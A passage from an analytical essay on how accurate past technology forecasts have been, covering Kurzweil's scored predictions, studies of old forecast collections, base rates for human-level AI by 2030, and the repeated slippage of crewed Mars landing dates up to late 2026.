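Luu gave Kurzweil only 7%, but he marked a different list, taken from Wikipedia, and he did it alone.

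Kurzweil gave no probabilities. If each "will" means 100% and the undecided cases are left out, his Brier scores, based on the volunteers' marks, are about 0.52 for 2009 and 0.74 for 2019, both much worse than the 0.25 baseline. This test is harsh on a writer trying to describe a future world in detail, since a random description would have been almost entirely wrong. Armstrong thought that getting even 30% right was much better than chance. But nobody has marked a comparable list by an ordinary well-informed person in 1999, so it is hard to know how much credit Kurzweil deserves.

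The volunteers often disagreed. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of their marks for a statement is 0 if they all agree and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". Across the statements in the 2019 list, it averaged 0.97. They disagreed most, at 1.7, about whether computers were so widespread that it was rarely an issue for a student not to have one.

They agreed completely on five statements, all of them false. These described phone calls with three-dimensional images, fully convincing simulated touch and similar uses of virtual reality. All five depend on the same technology, so they are closer to one large mistake than five separate ones.

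### How the same prediction can be right and wrong

Kurzweil argues that his critics are too strict about dates. He says his predictions were meant for whole decades, and that critics dismiss those that came true a year or two late. This can't explain most of the gap. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told the volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. Even without the 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct", Kurzweil's own score would be 78%.

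Most of the gap seems to come from how each side read the words. One prediction was "Most portable computers do not have keyboards." Kurzweil marked it correct because MP3 players, cameras and phones are computers too. He points out that his original passage was about devices that make phone calls and give directions, which is a fair defence. But when he marked another prediction, that people would mainly use portable computers, his evidence was that laptops, which have keyboards, were outselling desktops. Both predictions look correct only if "portable computer" means something different in each.

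Kurzweil also predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing music players that people clipped to their sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Some of his other examples, such as a running shoe with a processor in the sole, fit the wording much better, but they show only that such products existed, not that they were common.

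A third case is Kurzweil's prediction that people would "typically" have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He reached nearly a dozen by counting the printer on a person's desk, and said that chips with several processor cores would soon take the total past twelve. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil says "common" when a product is merely on sale, and "typical" when most people would say "common".

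Armstrong told volunteers not to give ambiguous statements such generous readings. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. This is the right test for anyone who uses forecasts to plan, though it penalises a forecaster who was roughly right about what was coming but described it badly.

Kurzweil also graded himself leniently where the wording was clear. He had predicted that people would create most text by speech recognition. He conceded that they did not, but marked the prediction "partially correct" because dictation apps had just become popular.

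How the predictions are split up also changes the score, and sometimes raises it. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for the passage even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

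### Computing power, software and daily life

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions, at least for 2009, were about raw computing power. In the 1990s he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do about a trillion calculations a second, and by 2009 a buyer could get close to that with a $500 graphics card and $500 of other parts. He also expected the fastest supercomputers to match his estimate for the brain, 20 million billion calculations a second. The machine he cites as running at the time did a little over a twentieth of that, but IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012, only three years late.

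Kurzweil was also too generous in grading his prediction that people would link idle computers over the internet into a virtual supercomputer with the computing power of a brain. He marked it correct, but the largest such network he cites had less than a fifth of that power.

The hardware predictions for 2019 did much worse. Kurzweil expected a computer costing a few thousand dollars to match the brain by then. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro costing over $10,000, which did about 11 trillion calculations a second and was nearly 2,000 times too slow. Apple desktops are an expensive way to buy computing power, but choosing a cheaper machine would not close the gap. He also expected chips to commonly use three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still make them from silicon.

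Some of his software forecasts have proved more accurate. He predicted wide use of neural networks, reliable speech recognition and machine translation, and people dismissed some of these ideas in 1999. In 2020, another reader of Armstrong's results observed that several of these predictions had only recently come true. This reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software.

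Kurzweil's predictions about how people would live were his least accurate. Faster computers alone do not make people wear displays in their glasses or prefer virtual meetings, because products also have to be cheap, comfortable and better than what people already use. Most meetings and lessons did briefly move online in 2020, as he had predicted for 2019, but because of a pandemic. He also expected computing to bring continued economic growth by 2009, but that year fell in a severe recession. The New Atlantis singles out this prediction from a mostly negative review in Forbes.

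Kurzweil has repeatedly postponed his forecasts of longer lives. In 2001 he said that "within ten years" medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he had postponed this by 18 years, to 2029. He had originally claimed that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

Some defenders say Kurzweil is right about what will happen but that his dates are roughly ten years too early. This is plausible for speech recognition, but the claim is hard to disprove. Many of his predictions describe technologies that people will keep using once they have them, so his score should rise over time even if his dates were no better than guesses.

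### The 2029 date now

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

Hassabis's latest forecast and Legg's long-held one are both close to Kurzweil's, but Legg drew on Kurzweil's work, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Critics still object to Kurzweil's certainty. *Machines of Loving Grace* disputes the claim that an exponential trend proves the singularity is inevitable, and Kurzweil's record doesn't justify that much confidence. The volunteers marked 42% of his predictions for ten years ahead as correct and 24% of those for twenty years ahead, and he chose 2029 thirty years in advance.

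It is also unclear what will count as success in 2029. An AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" would have to be able to repair a roof and look after a toddler, which goes well beyond Hassabis's definition of AGI. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a narrower standard, which is passing a Turing test under detailed rules that the two men negotiated. Chatbots have already fooled people in short conversations, but that does not settle the bet.

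Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win their bet if a computer first passed the Turing test in 2033, but says he would still consider his own vision "essentially correct" because, in his view, Kapor thinks it will take centuries if it happens at all. This is a reasonable argument about which man better understood the technology, but it would not help anyone who had made plans for 2029.

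## Old lists of technology forecasts, scored decades later

Kurzweil's results are easier to judge alongside those of other forecasters. Researchers have scored several large collections of old technology forecasts, and the share that came true ranges from about a third to three quarters. Much of that spread comes from differences in which forecasts the researchers chose and how they scored them, so the collections don't provide a single base rate for technology forecasts. They do suggest which kinds of forecast tend to come true.

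### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a former nuclear strategist at the RAND research institute, co-founded the Hudson Institute and turned to long-range forecasting there. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that had not happened yet, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that left the expert wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation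 of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

This test is harder to pass than it looks, because the scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If seven experts gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Kahn and Wiener would probably have scored better under a majority vote.

Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, including aerospace, 50% or fewer were correct. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

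Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell. Falling costs let more people experiment with the technology, which kept the trend going. Hibernation research had no comparable trend. If Albright is right, Legg had good reason to trust his curve for computing power, but not his guess about algorithms.

The space forecasts had mixed results. Television broadcast directly from satellites to homes was one of the four best-rated forecasts on the list. Kahn and Wiener also expected permanent crewed satellites and lunar installations, interplanetary travel, and artificial moons that would light large areas at night. By the end of 2000, a crew had just moved into the International Space Station, but nobody lived on the Moon or had travelled to another planet. Satellite television depended on electronics and had paying customers, while the failed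 forecasts required people to build very large things in space.

Kahn and Wiener left their boldest ideas off the main list, including four that Hassabis links in his argument. They put "true" artificial intelligence, practical nuclear fusion and room-temperature superconductors among 25 possibilities they considered less likely by 2000, and interstellar travel in a separate list of ten radical ideas.

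The authors called the 25 less likely items even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", or roughly 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put the main 100 above 83%, which fits their remark that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. If they gave each forecast a 92.5% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 baseline. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read "very likely" as anything other than a prediction.

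### Mullins: 435 forecasts from 16 documents

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered a wider range of subjects, including population and the economy. Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team could determine the outcomes of only 435.

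Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted in 1970 for 1990 had to happen between 1984 and 1996. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, she used that instead. Events that came too early counted as failures, as did those that came too late. Under the same rule, a five-year forecast of AGI made in mid-2025 would succeed only if AGI arrived between the start of 2029 and the end of 2031, so arrival in 2027 would be too early.

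Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%. The rate for technology was similar, at 47 out of 128 (37%), but the method of forecasting made a large difference:

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
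| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Nearly all the forecasts based on expert opinion came from a single RAND report of 1964, so the bottom row may reflect the faults of that report more than those of experts in general. Some of its forecasts were very hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her evidence doesn't support this for expert opinion, which had a success rate of 17% after she removed outliers. Her statistical test did not show that the experts did worse than guessing, but that isn't evidence that they did better.

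She also concluded that forecasters are as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That comparison can only include events that eventually happened, because the others have no date to compare with the prediction. It therefore omits all forecasts of things that never happen, which are the clearest cases of optimism.

Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ten-year forecasts, at 34%. One reason may be that the permitted error grows with the length of the forecast: a ten-year forecast can miss by three years either way, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. This can't be the whole explanation, because the company's earlier study of technology forecasts used a similar rule, and there 38–39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded but only 14% of longer ones.

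Two of the documents were NASA reports from the 1970s about the future of space technology. In one, 19 of 28 forecasts came true (68%), and in the other, 15 of 37 did (41%). The combined rate was 52%. That is a good record for spaceflight, but NASA was partly forecasting what it planned to build, and an agency with a budget and an approved project can do a lot to make such a forecast come true. In 1975, for example, NASA forecast that its relay satellites would handle data at gigabit rates by 2000.

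### Military technology for 2020

The highest score, an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts from 1990s publications that described warfare in about 2020, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists marked the forecasts in their own fields. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to the most knowledgeable.

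A technology counted as available if any developed country had thoroughly tested a working system, if a company was selling one, or if anyone was using one, even experimentally. This is a reasonable standard for an army, which may develop a weapon and not need it for years. It is also much easier to meet than the standard in Kurzweil's claims, which was that people would commonly use a product.

Kott and Perconti left out forecasts that were too vague to assess, which probably raised the score. But they also deleted the forecasters' caveats, which made the scoring stricter. They treated a statement that a technology might be available if research went well as a statement that it would be available.

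They point out that 0.76 is close to the 72% accuracy of 18 forecasts made in 1981 about mental health care 30 years later. But half of those forecasts were that something would not happen, which is often the safer prediction.

As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did best. Those about sensors, communications, command systems and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. Two groups of judges found the same pattern in forecasts made about 30 years apart, so it is one of the better-supported results in this field. The gap is smaller in the military study, perhaps because an experimental weapon was enough to count.

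Kott and Perconti also suggested a looser measure, which counts a forecast as correct if the field has advanced significantly and people are still actively working on it. By this measure, 89% of the forecasts were correct. The measure may help a research manager decide what to fund, but it can't be used to predict when a technology will arrive. For example, a 1990s forecast of interstellar probes by 2020 might have counted as correct because of the research on Breakthrough Starshot.

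In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a summary for NATO, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy of these forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Muehlhauser knew of all these studies when he wrote his 2019 review, and had commissioned the one by Mullins. He still concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts, partly because of their vague wording and missing probabilities.

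Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Another forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but neither of the sources the team found had a figure for 2000.

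The more serious problem is that nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were. A forecaster can score well by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To measure difficulty, researchers need to know what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple extension of the trend would have predicted, but they rarely know either. Muehlhauser was not convinced by Mullins's 21% success rate for a random guess. That figure assumes that the predicted event happens at some point within a 59-year period, but some predicted events, such as human hibernation, may never happen.

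These objections apply more strongly to the overall percentages than to comparisons within a study. Albright's panel used the same scale for computers and aircraft, so the gap between the two is informative even if the 45% is not. Kahn and Wiener could still have chosen easier forecasts about computers, though few people in 1967 would have considered them easier.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

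Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Muehlhauser worked for, wanted to know how well reasonably thoughtful people predict the future when they aren't professional forecasters. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he asked the research group Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people already called them the "Big Three" and because their fame came from their stories.

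Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction. It marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient", with no trend to support it). The table shows predictions for 30 or more years ahead, excluding the ambiguous ones. Its last column covers only the predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty.

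| Writer | All correct | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Strangely, Asimov and Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on their predictions overall. Arb's scorers judged difficulty when they could already know the outcome, and people normally use "prescient" for a prediction that came true. The scorers may have unintentionally given the successes higher difficulty ratings.

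Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The results are therefore better evidence of what the writers expected than of whether they got the timing right. Only 18 of the clearly resolved predictions were difficult, purely about technology and definitely dated, and 11 of those were correct.

In 1949, Clarke wrongly predicted that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. In 1950, he correctly predicted that the first spacecraft to survey the planets would carry no people and would not try to land. Karnofsky thought that Heinlein made many outlandish predictions about space travel, and that many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

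Karnofsky concluded that the three writers were mediocre as a group but far from hopeless. He argues that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they are too confident. He has a stake in the question, since he also argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. He thinks people should take AI forecasts seriously if they are even as good as Asimov's.

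Dan Luu, who gave Kurzweil a score of 7%, disagrees. He concluded that the futurists he examined from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists had a poor record. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and found others' predictions too vague to score. Luu blames their methods, such as treating computers or biotechnology as the answer to everything and assuming exponential progress, and he sees their record as a reason to doubt newer forecasts that use similar methods.

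Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because they studied different forecasters. People become well-known futurists by making striking predictions, so Luu's group was likely to include bolder forecasters than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky has the better argument against dismissing a forecast just because it sounds like science fiction. But he deliberately ignored how confident the writers were, and Arb estimated many of their dates, so his evidence gives little reason to trust the year in a forecast for 2030.

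### Choosing a reference class for 2030

The collections give very different base rates, depending on which earlier forecasts seem most like the new one:

| Reference class | Source of the figure | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Military information technology | Kott and Perconti | 87%, with partial credit |
| Computing and communication | Albright | About 80% |
| Space technology | NASA reports scored by Mullins | 52% |
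| Difficult predictions | Arb's three writers together | 40% |
| Technology, ten or more years ahead | Mullins | 37% |
| Human-level AI, deadline passed by 2012 | Armstrong and Sotala | 0 of 15 |

Nobody seems to have scored a set of forecasts specifically about transformative technologies, meaning those that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Arb's difficult predictions and the forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed are the closest substitutes, and both are flawed.

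Hassabis's forecast could also be classed with those of other people who build the technology. That class includes NASA's reports, whose forecasts were 52% correct, and Simon and Newell's four predictions for 1967, none of which came true on time. Unlike Simon and Newell, NASA knew roughly how to build most of what it predicted. Hassabis seems closer to Simon and Newell, since he says AGI may need further breakthroughs. His experience building AI helps even less with the space half of his claim, because DeepMind doesn't build rockets.

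Consider the claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. If it belongs with forecasts about computing, the starting estimate is 80%. If it belongs with the expired forecasts of human-level AI, the record is 0 out of 15. A starting estimate of exactly zero would be unreasonable, since it would mean that nothing can happen for the first time. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

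(successes + 1) ÷ (forecasts + 2) = 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%

The forecasts from the two classes therefore differ by a factor of about 13. If human-level AI arrives in time, the 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the 6% forecast gets 0.88. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.64 and less than 0.01, respectively.

The 6% is probably too low, because the 15 failures all have the same cause. If they count as a single failure, Laplace's rule gives 1 ÷ 3, or 33%.

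The 80% is probably too high, because most of the successful computing forecasts described more powerful, cheaper or more widely used versions of existing machines. Kahn and Wiener did not put "true" artificial intelligence in that group. The forecast by DeepMind's founders falls somewhere between the two classes. Giving the 80% and the 6% equal weight would produce a starting estimate of 43%, but no rule requires equal weights.

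The forecast of galactic settlement shows the problem with using too broad a reference class. Judged by the record of NASA's reports, settlement would have a 52% chance of beginning in 2030, which is plainly far too high. Those reports were also about space, but they described equipment the agency was planning or could reasonably expect to develop. Forecasts of people travelling beyond the Moon are a closer match, and there have been enough predicted dates for a crewed Mars landing to form a separate class.

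## Dates set for people on Mars, 1969 to 2026

Mars is the easiest test of forecasts about settling space. Proxima Centauri is about 700,000 times farther away than Mars at its closest, and uncrewed spacecraft have been landing on Mars since the 1970s. Officials have been setting dates for sending people there since 1969, the year of the first Moon landing.

### Official plans

In August 1969, less than two weeks after Apollo 11 returned, Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of the Saturn V Moon rocket, presented a plan for Mars to a group advising President Nixon. The plan called for a crewed mission in 1982, using nuclear-powered stages assembled in Earth orbit, according to Seradata's *Von Braun’s 1982 NASA manned Mars mission plan* (2008). NASA's head, Thomas Paine, told the vice-president that people might go in "the early 1980s".

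They had some reason for optimism. *Humans to Mars*, a NASA history of mission planning, quotes von Braun as writing in 1965 that one Saturn V would carry twice the payload of NASA's entire space programme until then.

In September 1969, Nixon's advisers in the Space Task Group gave him their report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program*. It made landing people on Mars before the end of the century a long-term goal and offered three options. The most ambitious required NASA's budget to more than double by 1980, according to NASA. The group's other aims included a space station for 50 to 100 people and a Moon base for 25 (The Hill, *NASA’s forgotten plan to land people on Mars in the 1980s*). But NASA's budget was already shrinking by the time of the first Moon landing (Sky at Night Magazine, *Wernher von Braun's forgotten mission to Mars*). Of the major new projects, Nixon approved only the space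 shuttle.

In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative, a plan to finish a space station, return people to the Moon and then send them to Mars. Senator Al Gore complained that it had "no money, no timetable, and no plan". The following year, Bush called for an American flag on Mars by 2019.

NASA's study of the initiative put the cost at $471–541 billion between 1991 and 2025, according to The Hill. That is roughly $13–15 billion a year, at a time when NASA's whole budget was about $11 billion. The National Academy of Sciences largely agreed with the study, but the White House and Congress reacted with hostility, mainly because of the price, according to NASA. Space War's *George H.W. Bush's overlooked legacy in space exploration* adds other causes, including an economic downturn, the flaw in the Hubble Space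 Telescope and a space station whose cost had grown from $8 billion to $40 billion.

George W. Bush, the next president to propose a Mars mission, avoided a large budget and set no date. His 2004 plan would return people to the Moon by 2020 and send them to Mars later. NASA had learned from 1989 and tried hard to keep to the budget announced in 2004, according to Lunar Networks' *vision thing* (2010), but it still fell behind. In 2010 President Obama cancelled the Moon programme and called for people to orbit Mars by the mid-2030s, with a landing to follow. The Trump administration put the Moon first again in 2017.

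NASA's current head, Jared Isaacman, thinks nuclear propulsion could put four people on Mars in 10 to 15 years, or between 2036 and 2041. He said it could be the route with "the fewest miracles required".

Von Braun's date was 13 years away, Bush's 29 and Obama's about 25. A president serves eight years at most, so Bush's and Obama's plans left most of the spending to successors who had their own priorities.

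### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 to settle Mars, and he doesn't need Congress to approve his goal. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk updates the SpaceX timeline for Mars* (2026), he has said at least a dozen times that people could be on Mars within years. The article reports his statements from 2009, 2020 and 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk prépare le vol le plus important de Starship* (2026) reports that he gave an uncrewed flight a 50% chance. The other dates below come from an interview with the Wall Street Journal (2011), conference appearances (2016 and 2017) and his social media posts (2022 to 2025). Where he gave a launch date for a crew, the table puts the landing in the following year.

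| Statement | Uncrewed ship | People on Mars | Years ahead (people) | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 2020 | 11 | Missed |
| 2011 | – | 2021 at best, 2026–2031 at worst | 10–20 | Best case missed |
| 2016 | 2018 | 2025 | 9 | Both missed |
| 2017 | 2022 ("aspirational") | 2025 | 8 | Both missed |
| 2020 | – | 2026 ("highly confident"), 2024 at best | 6 | Out of reach |
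| 2022 | – | 2029 | 7 | Open |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2029, if uncrewed landings go well | 5 | Uncrewed date out of reach, so the condition fails |
| 2025 | 2026 (50%) | 2029 at the earliest, 2031 more likely | 4–6 | Uncrewed date out of reach, crewed date open |
| July 2026 | "A few years sooner" than people | 2031–2033 | 5–7 | Open |

Nobody has landed on Mars yet, so the full delay is unknown. If Musk's latest forecast is right and people arrive in 2032, his forecasts from 2009, 2016, 2017 and 2020 will have been 12, 7, 7 and 6 years too early, an average of 8. Those forecasts looked 8.5 years ahead on average, so getting to Mars would have taken about twice as long as he predicted. Even if a crew left at the next opportunity and landed in 2029, the average delay would be five years.

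When a project runs on schedule, the time remaining falls by one year every year. Musk's estimate of the time until people reach Mars fell from 11 years in 2009 to six in December 2020, a little under half that rate. It has stayed about the same since then, at five to seven years in July 2026. In 2016 he expected to send an uncrewed ship in two years, and the next opportunity to send one is now about two years away.

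The 2025 forecast of an uncrewed flight is the easiest to score fairly because Musk gave a probability, 50%. If no ship leaves by the end of the year, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.25. The 2020 forecast of a crewed landing will have a score of 0.81 if "highly confident" meant 90%.

None of the seven forecasts has come true, counting the official dates of 1982, 2000 and 2019 and the same four forecasts by Musk. As with human-level AI, the record could only be one of failure until the event first happened. Forecasts of steps towards Mars are more informative because some of those steps have now happened.

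One such step was reaching orbit with Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars. On 28 September 2019, Musk said he wanted to try to reach orbit in less than six months. Starship first reached orbit exactly seven years later, on 28 September 2026, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026). These dates make the delay look slightly worse than it was, since some earlier test flights had deliberately stopped just short of orbital speed.

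### Where things stood in November 2026

SpaceX launched Starship's fifteenth test flight on 13 November. The upper stage, which would carry the crew or cargo, circled the Earth 14 times before the launch tower's arms caught it. SpaceX had never recovered an upper stage before. It had caught the booster on three earlier flights but lost it on this one because a low-fuel alarm cut short the engine burn meant to return it to the launch tower, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. One catch doesn't show that SpaceX can routinely inspect, repair and relaunch the rocket.

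Starship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so it has to refuel from tankers there before going on to the Moon or Mars. SpaceX has moved propellant between tanks inside one ship, but never from one ship to another. In October 2024, WordlessTech's *Orbital Refueling Test of Starship* reported that SpaceX could be ready to try this in early 2025. The company's president now hopes to attempt it in early 2027, two years later than that.

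The number of tankers each flight will need is also uncertain. Thomas reports in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon* that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's independent safety panel, put the latest estimate for a Moon landing at around 22 launches. Musk replied that it would be more like six to eight. A NASA programme manager said Musk's figure was closer to SpaceX's plans, while Isaacman called it Starship's "ultimate potential end state". 24tv.ua's *Илон Маск и NASA разошлись во мнениях* cites earlier estimates of 10 to 20 from Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA. At one launch a week, six tankers would take a month and a half and 22 would take five months, during which the stored propellant slowly boils away.

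The late-2026 launch window for Mars opened without a Starship, and SpaceX cannot send one before the window closes because it won't try refuelling until 2027. As late as June, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still described a fleet of five. By August, Defector's *Let's Remember Some Publications That Said We Would Get To Mars* (2026) looked back at the outlets that had promised an arrival by 2026.

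Three other spacecraft did leave for Mars, all of them small, robotic and launched on conventional rockets. ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars's moon Phobos* (2026) reports that Japan launched MMX on 20 October to collect samples from Phobos. NASA's twin ESCAPADE probes, which will study how the solar wind strips away the Martian atmosphere, swung past the Earth on 7 and 9 November and set off for Mars.

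SpaceX's priority is now the Moon. Zimmerman's July article in the New York Post, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (2026), quotes Musk as saying that a city there would be "much faster to complete", within about ten years. The same week, he forecast that SpaceX would send thousands of people to the Moon and Mars in the next ten years. He expected up to tens of thousands at a Moon base alone, which he admitted was an outrageous number when only about a dozen people had ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

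The Moon dates are slipping too. Earlier in 2026 SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed landing in March 2027, but by October its lander team had moved the first landing to the end of 2027, according to *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026). NASA's Artemis programme, which is paying SpaceX for the lander, sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. In late 2025 Billings still described the next mission, Artemis III, as a crewed landing in 2027. It is now planned for next summer as a mission in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practise docking with the landers. Boston 25 News' *SpaceX aims for first double catch of Starship* gives 2028 as the earliest date for a landing, on Artemis IV.

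NASA may not use Starship for that landing, because it has also hired Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, and will use whichever lander is ready first. Precourt's panel intends to recommend that NASA revise its plans for the mission. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of NASA landing astronauts on the Moon at 30% by the end of 2028 and 42% by the end of 2029. A crewed flight to Mars needs Starship's refuelling to work and much else, so anyone who accepts those odds has reason to doubt the 2031 date for Mars.

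### Why Mars dates slip

The Earth goes round the Sun in about 365 days and Mars in 687, so the time before the two planets return to the same alignment is

1 ÷ (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months.

For about a month in every 26, a spacecraft can travel to Mars using relatively little fuel. An engine problem that would delay a satellite launch by six weeks delays a Mars mission by 26 months if it happens just before this window.

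Musk's latest forecast, that people will land in five to seven years, leaves no time for such a delay. He wants an uncrewed ship to land first. The launch window after November 2026 comes 26 months later, in about January 2029, and a ship that left then could arrive later that year. A crew could leave in about March 2031 and land towards the end of that year, within his range. If the refuelling isn't ready by January 2029, or the uncrewed ship crashes and SpaceX needs a second attempt, the crew can't leave until about May 2033 and would land in late 2033 or early 2034, after the range has ended.

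ESCAPADE partly avoided the problem. NASA launched the probes in November 2025, when Mars was on the far side of the Sun, and kept them about a million miles from Earth until the planets lined up. This method makes the launch date flexible, but the arrival date still depends on the planets' positions, and a crew would use up a year of food and air while waiting.

The tests also have to happen in order. SpaceX can't test a Mars landing until it has refuelled a Starship in orbit, and it can't do that until the ship lasts long enough to meet its tankers. Behind the Black's *The plan for SpaceX’s first demo in-orbit refueling mission of Starship* quotes a NASA official as saying the refuelling test needs a ship that can stay in orbit for at least three to four weeks, whereas November's flight lasted 22.5 hours.

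Suppose five steps remain: refuelling a ship, keeping it working for months, landing it on Mars, keeping a crew alive and launching them home. If each independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.8^5, or 33%. Finishing one step early rarely helps, because the ship still has to wait until Earth and Mars are in the right positions.

A typical round trip to Mars takes about two and a half years, including the wait there for the planets to line up again. Astronauts on the International Space Station receive supplies every few months and can be home within hours if something breaks. A Mars crew would have neither option, so the equipment for recycling air and water has to run for the whole trip on the spare parts aboard. Engineers can test this equipment on the ground while others work on Starship, which has never carried anyone, but a full-length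 test still takes two and a half years.

The plans of 1969 and 1989 ended over money. SpaceX has customers who pay for satellites and Moon landings, and its Mars missions have to wait for the time and money left over from that work. NASA awarded the company $2.89 billion in 2021 to develop a Moon lander and another $1.15 billion in 2022, as Spaceflight Now's *Starship booster catch brings NASA, SpaceX closer to Artemis 3 Moon landing* reports. SpaceX has no comparable contract to land people on Mars. It also has shareholders, and when investors asked about the satellites that Starship would carry on its first orbital flight, the finance chief answered that the deployment should make money.

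All of these obstacles are foreseeable, and a forecaster could allow for them. Musk, for example, has known about launch windows since he founded SpaceX. Psychologists call the failure to allow for such obstacles the planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. People planning a project picture the steps they intend to take and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took.

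In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took 56. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. Musk may also overrun his worst case. In 2011 he said that getting people to Mars would take 15 to 20 years at worst. That period ends in 2031, which is now the earliest year in his forecast.

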